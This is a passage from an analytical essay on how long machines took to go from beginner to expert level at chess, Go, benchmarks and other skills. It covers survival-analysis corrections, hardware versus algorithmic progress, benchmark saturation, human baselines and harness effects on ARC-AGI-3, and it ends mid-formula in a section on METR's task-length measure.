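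Going from 800 to 2902 in 49 years averages about 43 points a year. At that rate, under Elo's formula, each year's best program would score 56% against the previous year's. The next table shows how long a steady gain takes to cover 2,000 points, roughly the distance from a beginner to the world champion.

| Points gained per year | Score against the previous year's program | Years to gain 2,000 points |
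|---|---|---|
| 25 | 54% | 80 |
| 43 | 56% | 47 |
| 100 | 64% | 20 |
| 400 | 91% | 5 |

Even a program that beat its predecessor nine times in ten every year would need five years.

Real progress was less even. The approximate ratings for Bernstein's program and Deep Thought imply a gain of about 56 points a year from 1957 to 1988, while those for Deep Thought and Rybka imply only 20 a year. Part of that slowdown appears because Deep Thought used special chips and Rybka ran on ordinary computers. From 2006 to 2020, the top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 to 3558, or 47 points a year. Chess programs therefore kept improving at about their long-run pace after they had passed the best human players.

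### Why the human range is wider in some skills

Under Elo's formula, a player with a 2,000-point lead is 100,000 times as strong as their opponent. Other human differences are much smaller. AI Impacts estimates that the fastest runners cover 100 metres in half the time of mediocre ones. In *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant cites the psychologist David Wechsler, who found in 1935 that for abilities with a natural unit of measurement, the best person in a thousand is often only two or three times as good as the worst.

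Much of this contrast comes from the rating scale. Suppose a game consists of 25 separate exchanges, and whoever wins more of them wins the game. A player with a 60% chance of winning each exchange wins about 85% of games. That player's lead is 70 Elo points when measured on single exchanges but nearly 300 when measured on whole games, so a long game turns a modest advantage into a large difference in rating.

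The scale also affects comparisons with animals. Another participant in the discussion cites a 1960s experiment on learning to pick the odd object out of a group. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best humans needed 138. The gap between monkeys and children is slightly larger than the gap between children and the best humans when measured by subtraction (710 trials against 622), but much smaller when measured by division (1.9 times against 5.5). Both calculations are correct, but the comparison also mixes ability with age.

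Practice also widens the range of human skill. Strong chess players train for years, while the best ImageNet labeller had practised on 500 photographs. AI Impacts notes that few people label such images for fun, so nobody knows how well a talented and highly trained person would do. Its five untrained testers scored between 74% and 89%. The program that won the 2013 contest scored 88.3%, slightly below the best of them, so for much of the three years programs were within the range of untrained people.

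The time a machine takes to reach champion level depends partly on the number of human competitors, because a larger group usually has a stronger champion. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. With a standard deviation of 300 rating points, the larger group's champion would be about 700 points stronger. A program that improves by 43 points a year would need about 16 years to go from matching the smaller group's champion to matching the larger group's.

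Equal steps on a scale can also require very unequal effort. At 50 Elo points for each doubling of computing speed, the value that best fits Deep Blue, gaining 2,000 points from speed alone would take 40 doublings, or about a trillion times as much computing. The last 50 points would require adding about as much speed as the first 1,950 combined. The ImageNet range was much shorter on its own scale. Going from the median untrained tester to the trained one meant cutting errors from 19% to 5.1%, which is less than two halvings.

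### What similar brains can tell us

Yudkowsky bases his argument on brains rather than test scores. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* similarly argues that, for at least some designs, small changes near genius level can produce large gains in intelligence.

AI Impacts replies that people would differ however hard it was to build a better brain, because each generation brings new harmful mutations that natural selection removes only gradually. Breaking a random part can make a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. This is a good answer to the claim that similar brains make the last step easy, and it also means that a wide human range doesn't by itself show that the step is hard.

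Alexander thought mutations left too much unexplained, because an average person still seems much further from a mouse than from Einstein. He considered three other explanations:

- Brains did not evolve for chess, so most people play it very inefficiently. He compared them to a child whose powerful computer is locked to the game Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks.
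- Machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and the average happens to fall within the human range.
- Humans are so far above other animals that the range among them really is enormous.

He doubted the first explanation because self-driving cars also seemed stuck between bad and good human drivers in 2017, even though driving relies on abilities that brains did evolve for. The second describes language models well, but it surprised him that the average would so often fall within the human range. The reader's point about contests may explain part of that. He thought the third fitted the data best but found it hard to believe.

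### Do sudden jumps support Yudkowsky?

AlphaGo Zero is the best example of a machine crossing the human range quickly. In three days of self-play, it went from random moves to beating the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The opening post in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* excludes such cases because the first weak programs had appeared decades earlier, but it concedes that the leap from self-play may be more relevant to forecasting. Researchers needed decades to find a method that could reach the top, but the program that used it passed through the human levels in days of training.

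General-purpose models sometimes improve sharply from one release to the next. According to the magazine Skeptic, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored at the 25th percentile in mathematics on the Graduate Record Exam, a test for applicants to postgraduate courses, and its successor GPT-4 scored at the 80th. In the verbal section, the score rose from the 63rd percentile to the 99th. If the scores follow a bell curve, these are gains of about 1.5 and 2 standard deviations. Such gains move a model past many applicants, but they are much smaller than the gap between an average person and the best in a million. FrontierMath scores rose even faster, but we would need scores from ordinary people and specialists on the same problems to tell how quickly a model crossed the human range.

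Comparing released models also doesn't show how quickly skill improved between releases. If one model performs below typical people and the next, released a year later, performs above experts, the improvement from one level to the other may have taken a day or most of the year. Testing versions saved during development would help show which.

Language models have improved more slowly than Yudkowsky's picture suggests in areas where their progress is easier to follow. They had passed the average chess.com user by 2025 but were still well below the median grandmaster in October 2026. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein. He added that the delay so far was about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He also said that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

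Some of his defenders attribute the slowdown near human level to the way language models learn. Training on human writing quickly brings a model to roughly the level of the people who wrote it, and going further requires better data or new methods. A different kind of AI might not slow down there, but this argument means current models can't count as evidence against his view, so only a future system could test it.

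These systems are also hard to place on Yudkowsky's line at all. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that anyone who describes intelligence as growing exponentially assumes that intelligences can be ranked in a single order. Models that won olympiad gold but misread most clocks have no obvious place in such an order.

A fair test would follow one general-purpose system through many skills, including some that people practise for years, and compare it with beginners, typical adults and champions on the same tasks. If it went from beginner to champion in most of these skills within weeks, Yudkowsky's original picture would look right. If it matched typical adults in most of them but then needed years more research to match the champions, that would count heavily against it.

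## Have the intervals become shorter?

Among the skills that machines have matched, those that people began working on before 1980 took a median of 48.5 years, and those begun since took a median of nine. Part of this difference is real, but part of it comes from counting only successes. A skill begun in 2016, for example, can be counted in 2026 only if machines matched it within ten years.

The table lists 25 skills in order of the first serious attempt. A plus sign marks an unfinished case, with the years counted up to 2026. The last column gives another defensible count. The dates are for whichever kind of machine matched experts first, so the table leaves out the slower progress of language models at chess.

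| Skill | First attempt | Matched people | Years | Standard | Another count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1951 | 1994 | 43 | World champion, by resignation | 45, to clear superiority in 1996 |
| Speech recognition | 1952 | 2016 | 64 | Working transcribers | 65, to a more careful transcriber |
| Translation | 1954 | 2018 | 64 | Professionals, single sentences | 72+, for whole articles |
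| Contest mathematics | 1956 | 2025 | 69 | Olympiad gold medallists | 6, from the 2019 proposal |
| Research mathematics | 1956 | Not yet | 70+ | Professional mathematicians | 40, to the Robbins proof |
| Chess | 1957 | 1997 | 40 | World champion, one match | 49, by ratings |
| Face matching | 1964 | 2017 | 53 | Typical forensic examiner | 50, ordinary people |
| Labelling photographs | 1966 | 2015 | 49 | One trained person | 5, from the first ImageNet contest |
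| Conversation | 1966 | 2025 | 59 | Ordinary people, short text chats | 75, from Turing's paper |
| Go | 1968 | 2016 | 48 | A leading professional | 49, the top-ranked player |
| Poker, two-player no-limit | 1970 | 2017 | 47 | Leading specialists | 19, from 1998 |
| Backgammon | 1974 | About 1994 | 20 | Leading players | 5, to the 1979 match |
| Scrabble | 1977 | 1998 | 21 | A former champion | 29, to the 2006 match |
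| Othello | About 1980 | 1997 | 17 | World champion | 2, to Rosenbloom's claim for Iago |
| Table tennis | 1985 | 2026 | 41 | Some ranked professionals | 39, amateurs |
| Driving | 1987 | 2025 | 38 | Average drivers, selected streets | 33, to public driverless taxis |
| Stratego | 2007 | 2025 | 18 | Best active player | 15, to third place online |
| StarCraft | 2010 | 2019 | 9 | Top 0.2% of ranked players | 20, by AI Impacts' dates |
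| Housework | 2010 | Not yet | 16+ | Ordinary adults | 1+, from the 2025 contest |
| Atari, 57 games | 2013 | 2020 | 7 | A games tester | No date for the best players |
| Drone racing | 2016 | 2023 | 7 | Champions | 9, to the Abu Dhabi race |
| Clock reading | 2016 | Not yet | 10+ | Typical adults | 5, to a program that could read varied photographs |
| Dota 2 | 2017 | 2019 | 2 | World champions, restricted game | 9+, for the full game |
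| Programming contests | 2022 | 2025 | 3 | Best student team | Decades, from early work on writing programs |
| Intuitive visual reasoning | 2026 | Not yet | 0+ | Adults | 7+, from tests in 2019 |

### Why recent skills look quick

Suppose that progress never speeds up. Every skill takes 5, 15, 25, 35 or 45 years, with equal chance, whenever work on it begins. In 2026 someone averages the skills that machines have matched so far, grouped by starting year:

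| Begun | Lengths finished by 2026 | Share finished | Average length of those finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 | 100% | 25 |
| 1986 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 80% | 20 |
| 2006 | 5, 15 | 40% | 10 |
| 2016 | 5 | 20% | 5 |

The average falls from 25 years to 5 only because the skills begun in 2016 have had less time to finish. The slower ones are still unfinished, so they are missing from the average. The 2016 group will also average 25 years, but only once the last of its skills finishes in 2061.

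### Counting the unfinished cases

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use survival analysis, which counts each unfinished case for as long as it was observed. A skill that machines still haven't matched after 20 years is recorded as taking more than 20 years.

The usual method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, estimates S(t), the share of skills still unmatched after t years:

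S(t) = product of (1 − d_i / n_i) over all finishing lengths t_i up to t

Here d_i is the number of skills that finished after exactly t_i years, and n_i is the number still in the count just before then. We can try the formula on the invented example, using five skills begun in 1956 and five begun in 2006. Each group has one skill of each length.

| Years | Still in the count | Finished | Share still unmatched |
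|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| 15 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 × 6/8 = 0.60 |
| 25 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40 |

Three of the skills begun in 2006 are counted only up to 20 years, because their outcomes after that are not yet known. The share of skills still unmatched falls below half at 25 years, so the correct estimate of the median is 25 years. The median for the seven skills that machines have already matched is only 15 years.

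Applied to the 25 real skills, the method gives a median of 41 years, compared with 40 for the finished ones alone. The correction matters more when we split the table by starting date:

| Begun | Skills | Unfinished | Median of the finished skills | Kaplan–Meier median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1980 | 13 | 1 | 48.5 | 49 |
| 1980 or later | 12 | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Counting the unfinished cases nearly doubles the median for recent skills, but it remains far below the median for earlier ones. Using AI Impacts' figure of 20 years for StarCraft and treating the full game of Dota 2 as unfinished raises the recent median only to 18 years.

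These figures are still weak evidence that the intervals have become shorter. The 95% range for the overall median runs from about 20 to 49 years. Only four of the 12 recent skills have been in the count for more than 16 years, so the median of 17 depends heavily on those four. The range also assumes a random sample of independent skills, but these are well-known cases picked by hand, and machines matched experts at several of them at about the same time for the same reasons.

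### Late starts

Survival analysis can't correct for a starting date that is too late. Researchers now often start counting when someone publishes a benchmark, and by then the best models may already be partway to human level.

Humanity's Sixth Sense, which the AI companies Scale AI and Elorian released in October 2026, is a current example. It has 522 questions about what a picture or video implies but does not show directly. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples such as whether two more books would fit on a library shelf and which way the wind is blowing a flag. Three leading models got both questions wrong on all three attempts.

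*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6%. Without the pictures, Astra scored 6.6%, so it could guess few answers from the wording alone. Scale Labs' leaderboard now puts Google's Gemini 4 Argon slightly ahead at 55.4%, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The human score may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept a question only if every reviewer agreed on the answer.

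Machines have therefore not yet matched people at intuitive visual reasoning, and it is unclear when the interval should start. If a model matches people in 2028, the interval would be two years counting from 2026. But the best model already had more than half the answers right at the start of that period, and Guo and colleagues cite tests of physical and social understanding from 2019.

Models' starting scores on other visual tests from the same year vary widely. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best model solved 10.6% of the tasks, while three people averaged 96.1%. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), whose tasks are also easy for people, the top model score was 65.6%, with three tries allowed at each task. Even if models improved equally quickly on all these tests, the intervals would differ because the models started at different distances from human level.

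### Forgotten failures and forgotten successes

People also tend to forget attempts that led nowhere. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) covered 3,765 benchmarks with at least one reported result. Only 51% had results from three or more dates, so nobody could follow progress on the rest for long. Some of those tests may have been poor or redundant, but if others measured skills that researchers gave up on, a history based on well-known benchmarks leaves those skills out.

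Choosing examples after the fact can greatly exaggerate progress. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reports that programs that check whether a logical formula can be true improved by 5% to 15% a year in regular competitions. But in a collection of problems that a researcher had picked to illustrate progress, the time to solve one problem fell from 1,805 seconds to 0.11 seconds in two years.

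In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that 43% of text benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. If benchmarks had always lasted equally long, we would expect a larger difference, so newer ones may be saturating sooner. But the difference could also be small because the study drew many of its benchmarks from developers' reports published since 2022, which were less likely to include older tests that were already saturated.

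The table also leaves out quick successes from long ago. Machines soon beat people at adding columns of figures and sorting lists, but few people now think of these as AI. The shortest interval in the table for a skill begun before 1980 is 20 years, probably more because people have forgotten the quick successes than because all the early skills were hard.

### Successes per year of trying

We can rely less on the starting dates by counting, for each skill, the years after research began in which machines had not yet matched human experts. Across all 25 skills, there were about 700 such years before 2015, and machines matched experts in five skills, all in the 1990s. From 2015 to 2026 there were 113 such years, and machines matched experts in 16 skills.

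| Period | Years of trying, all skills | Successes | Years of trying per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | 702 | 5 | 140 |
| 2015–2026 | 113 | 16 | 7 |

This is the best evidence in the table that progress sped up. Forgotten failures could explain only part of the difference. Adding ten unfinished skills begun before 2015 would raise the later figure from 7 to 14 years per success. Raising it to 140 would take nearly 200 such skills, even ignoring the unsuccessful years they would also add before 2015.

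Early successes that nobody remembers as AI are a bigger problem. Adding about 95 more successes from before 2015 would remove the difference, and computers took over many routine mental tasks in that period. The speed-up is therefore clear for skills that people still found impressive in the 1990s or later, but the table can't show that it applies to human skills in general.

### Faster computers and better programs

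A project that starts later can use faster computers. If computer speed doubled every two years, a project begun in 2017 had computers about a billion times as fast as those available in 1957.

Grace tried to separate the effect of hardware from that of better programs. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs about one handicap stone a year over three decades. Her evidence was consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress in each game, though she called the chess estimates very noisy.

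Chess programs' ratings have risen with both better computers and better software. In 2008 the Swedish rating list moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a newer operating system, and the programs gained an average of 120 points. On equal hardware, the version of Rybka that led in 2006 was about 200 points weaker than a later version.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes at least half of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. That share includes the changes to programs needed to use the extra power. AlphaGo also benefited from both extra power and program changes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, the program's largest version used 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary ones, far more computing than any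 earlier Go program was reported to use.

Estimates for language models give a similar split. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months (95% range 4.5 to 14.3 months), which makes programs about 2.7 times as efficient each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling prices of open models, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and estimated that efficiency grows about threefold a year. The computing used to train notable models grew by about 4.1 times a year. Multiplying 2.7 by 4.1 gives an elevenfold gain each year, and better programs account for about 40% of it on a logarithmic scale.

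However, hardware and software may not be separable in this way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the improvements behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small models, these together gave less than a tenfold gain. But one of them, replacing an older type of network called the LSTM with a transformer, saved much more computing at larger scale. It cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9 for a modest level of performance and 29 for a higher one.

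Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers, together with a better balance between model size and training data, accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They extrapolated this from models with at most 29 million weights, so the exact share is uncertain. If they are broadly right, the best ideas were valuable largely because developers could use them at scale.

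Larger budgets paid for much of the extra computing, so money isn't a separate explanation. The effect of more researchers is harder to measure. Grace points out that even when a chess program has a single author, it is unclear how much time they spent on it or how many ideas came from other people.

Faster computers can also shorten an interval even if research on that skill doesn't change. Suppose a skill becomes possible in 2016, when computers and general learning methods are good enough. A project begun in 1956 takes 60 years, and one begun in 2006 takes ten. Speech, face and photograph recognition roughly fit this pattern, so their intervals differ mostly because people started working on them at different times.

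### One model, many skills

Researchers have long reused methods. For example, the approach behind AlphaGo worked for chess with few changes. A general-purpose model goes further because the same trained system can improve at many skills at once. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares 39 models on 14 benchmarks between 2019 and 2025 and finds that the top scores rose on all of them together.

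General-purpose models can also overtake specialised systems. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra beat the specialised systems it was compared with by 10.7 points at finding objects in pictures and by 4.3 points at marking their exact outlines. If a model reaches human level at a skill before anyone has started a project on that skill, the interval has no obvious starting date.

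But the gains have not been equal across skills. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* found that models were less consistent at spatial reasoning than at recognising things. Guo and colleagues classified 8,573 wrong answers in their test and attributed 53% to misreading what was visible, 41% to misjudging what was not visible, and only 5% to faulty reasoning. Better reasoning alone would correct few of these mistakes, so we can't assume that progress in mathematics will soon bring a model to human level at this kind of vision.

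### What the quick skills have in common

Machines matched people in less than ten years at five skills in the table: Dota 2, programming contests, Atari games, drone racing and StarCraft. All five have clear scoring, and a program can practise them easily in a simulator or by running its answers against tests.

These features are not enough by themselves. Checkers, chess and Go also have exact rules and are easy for a computer to practice, but machines took at least 40 years to match human experts at each. Clear scoring and simulation became much more useful once researchers had learning methods that could use them and computers fast enough to run millions of trials. Clock reading is a more recent exception, even though a computer can draw any number of clocks and check every answer.

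Plentiful data, which housework still lacks, helped with translation, speech and conversation, but only after computers could process it. For example, the Canadian parliament was producing text in English and French long before anyone could train a translation program on it.

Commercial value is not associated with short intervals in this table. Speech recognition, translation and driving are all valuable and took between 38 and 64 years, while playing Atari games, which had little commercial use, took less time. Commercial value may still have sped up the work by attracting investment, but a useful product often has to meet a harder standard than a game program does, especially if its mistakes can injure someone.

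Clear scoring also affects which skills get into the table. Grace warns that qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer ones, partly because researchers use the measurements to guide their work. Speech recognition, for example, is much easier to measure on a fixed set of recordings than in all the places people want to use it. A table made up mostly of contests and benchmarks will therefore tend to make progress look faster than it is in everyday work.

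## How well do such milestones measure progress in AI?

When a machine matches a group of people on a test, this shows that it can do that test about as well as they can. We need separate evidence to conclude that it could do the same work elsewhere or that AI in general has advanced, because a test can be easier than the skill it is meant to measure, and small changes to how people or machines take the test can greatly affect the result.

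### Benchmarks that ran out early

Machines now reach the human score on a new benchmark much sooner than they used to. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that this once took decades and now routinely takes a few years. *Dynatask* (2022) reports that MNIST (a 1998 collection of handwritten digits), Switchboard and ImageNet each took several years to saturate, while three newer language benchmarks took about a year each. Both papers probably exaggerate the trend because they leave out benchmarks that machines had not yet beaten.

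One of the three newer benchmarks was GLUE, a set of nine tests of English released in 2018. Its creators thought that the methods of the time could not solve it. Nangia and Bowman (2019) report in *Human vs. Muppet* that the best average score rose from 70.0 to 83.9 in about a year. They gave the tests to crowd workers, who scored 87.1 after brief instructions and 20 examples per task. Models soon passed that score too.

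SQuAD is a reading test in which a model reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and picks out the words that answer a question. The score gives partial credit for overlapping words. In 2017 the best model scored 84.7% and people scored 91.2%, and models passed the human score a year later. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) reports that adding one distracting sentence to each paragraph cut the average score of 16 models from 75% to 36%. If the question asked who designed a bridge, for example, the new sentence might name the designer of a tunnel. Adding ungrammatical strings of words cut the average of four models to 7%. These models had evidently learned to look for words that resembled the question, which is often enough on ordinary paragraphs.

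Stronger models had similar trouble. Kiela and colleagues describe ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. People wrote its examples to try to fool the best models. Models that scored above 90% on the standard tests couldn't get above 50% on its later rounds, where guessing among the three answers would give 33%. But ANLI selects examples that fooled a model, and in the later rounds fewer than one in ten attempts to do so succeeded, so it overstates how often models fail on ordinary sentences.

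These models are old, and their successors are far better at reading. But a system can still pass a test without having the skill being tested, as when the Go program KataGo lost to players who built rings of stones.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks for language models and judged 29 of them highly saturated. Their index compares the best score with the fifth best:

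S = exp(−(gap / SE)²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE.

Suppose the best model gets 90% and the fifth best 88% on 1,000 questions. The usual formula gives an SE of 1.4 points, so S is 0.13, which is low. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, about 32, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate. That raises SE to 7.9 points and S to 0.94, which is very high. When they tried the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although the order changed little. The count of 29 is therefore uncertain. The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are, so a benchmark on which the five best models all score about 20% can count as saturated.

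Benchmarks with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, partly because the formula for saturation depends on the standard error, which is larger when there are fewer questions. Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to show that secrecy is useless. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer.

Bad questions also make high scores less meaningful. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model that scores 98% has probably learned some of the errors. Stanford HAI reports rates of invalid questions from 2% on the MMLU Math benchmark to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. However, the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be bad. The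 42% would then be 21 of those 50 questions, in a test of more than 1,300. This is more plausible, because leading models have scored above 95% on GSM8K, which would be very unlikely if 42% of its questions were invalid.

### Who took the test?

SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, has a similar human baseline. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reports that the benchmark's creators trained crowd workers, paid them about $23.75 an hour and took the majority answer of five workers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that the creators admitted only workers who scored at or above the median in training, and tested them on 100 questions from each task.

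If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five workers is right 94% of the time. Nangia and Bowman took a majority vote for GLUE as well, so both benchmarks compare a model with a group's majority answer, which probably scores higher than a typical worker. With only 100 questions per task in SuperGLUE, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so a model that leads by a point or two on one task hasn't clearly outperformed people.

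Nine people scored 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions with many tricks in the wording. The test's website used to say that they had outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed out the claim. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* notes that the nine people answered only some of the questions, while each model answers all of them five times. Tabbit (2026) gives the number as 25 questions per person and lists a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, at 86.6%, but marks its information as unverified. If that number is right, the human score comes from 225 answers, and its 95% confidence interval is at least as wide as 79% to 89%. The newer model has passed the human score, but both models are within that interval, so the test can't show whether the models or the people are better.

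Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and drew up a checklist for running them. They recommend first deciding which group the baseline should represent, then testing enough of its members on the same questions as the machine and publishing the details. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, add that the people tested should not belong to the research team, which would rule out the five labellers who retested ImageNet. They also recommend including easy questions to catch inattentive participants and reporting how much individuals differed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and what resources they could use, or to explain why there was no human comparison.

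Even with well-chosen human participants, a comparison is unfair if people and machines face different obstacles. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies psychology's distinction between what a creature knows and what it shows in a test. For example, babies drop their toys, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they know something about falling. Firestone suggests three remedies: giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. DeepMind used the first when it restricted AlphaStar's view and speed in StarCraft.

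The second remedy changed how researchers saw a well-known failure. Image networks confidently labelled some meaningless patterns as everyday objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People would never describe the patterns that way, but the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

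Other failures persist even when the test is fair. Researchers trained nine image networks to say whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine did little better than guessing. People find this task trivial, and they chose from the same two answers as the networks. Firestone concludes that the difference was real. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recommends control experiments to check that a test is fair. One simple control is to remove the pictures from a visual test, as Guo and colleagues did.

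### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so Astra can build on earlier work instead of reconstructing it.

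| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% in that harness.

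The Standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies, but there is a good case for using the Provider Adapter score to compare Astra with people, because a person playing a game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human, should also succeed in the Standard harness.

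ARC Prize tested an unusually large human sample of about 500 members of the public, paying them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This is a harder standard than the typical player's performance because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum reasoning used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

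ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that most people can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that two of 12 people completed every level of one game, and nine of 13 did so for another. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, similarly argues that the 100% listed for humans on the previous version of the benchmark should be about 53%. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability.

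In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize said when it released them that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

### The AI effect

Critics of such caution call it the AI effect, in which people stop counting a skill as a sign of intelligence once machines have it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. No milestone can count as progress if people change the standard after every success.

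The usual defense of researchers who stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence is that they had learned something from the machine that mastered it. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual activity. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could only play chess. After that, it would have been unreasonable to keep treating chess as a test of general intelligence, or to ignore how well the machine played.

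Both sides are right in some cases, and the timing of an objection helps show which side is right in a given case. ARC Prize stated the limits of its test before any model did well on it, so it did not change its standard in response to a result. Someone who accepts a test in advance and rejects it only after a machine passes should be able to point to something new, such as a flaw in the questions or a failure on a similar task.

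### What the experts expected

Forecasts show which skills researchers thought were hard. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016 about when machines would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. Each milestone received only a few dozen answers, so the median forecasts are rough.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Closest result so far |
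|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Beat leading two-player specialists in 2017 and professionals at six-player tables in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not yet shown |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | Top 0.2% of ranked players in 2019 |
| Beat games testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020, with a doubtful lead in Skiing |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students | 2050 | 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, by DeepSeekMath-V2 in 2025 |

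The researchers were a few years too pessimistic about games and probably decades too pessimistic about contest mathematics. However, the Putnam score comes from the model's developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the problems were already public. The researchers were too optimistic about laundry. Moravec had warned in 1988 against underestimating how hard it is to automate ordinary physical tasks.

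Few of the results match the survey's wording exactly, and wording can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When asked about automating every occupation, researchers gave a combined forecast of 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year difference suggests that such forecasts are poor evidence of when machines will match people in general, even where they correctly identify which skills are getting easier for machines.

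### Measuring by the length of the task

A milestone date also doesn't show how scores changed before it was reached. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* gives examples of benchmarks on which scores rose steadily, levelled off, or stood still and then jumped. The research organisation METR tries to track progress continuously by measuring the length of tasks a model can complete.

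METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to models. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. We can write the curve as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

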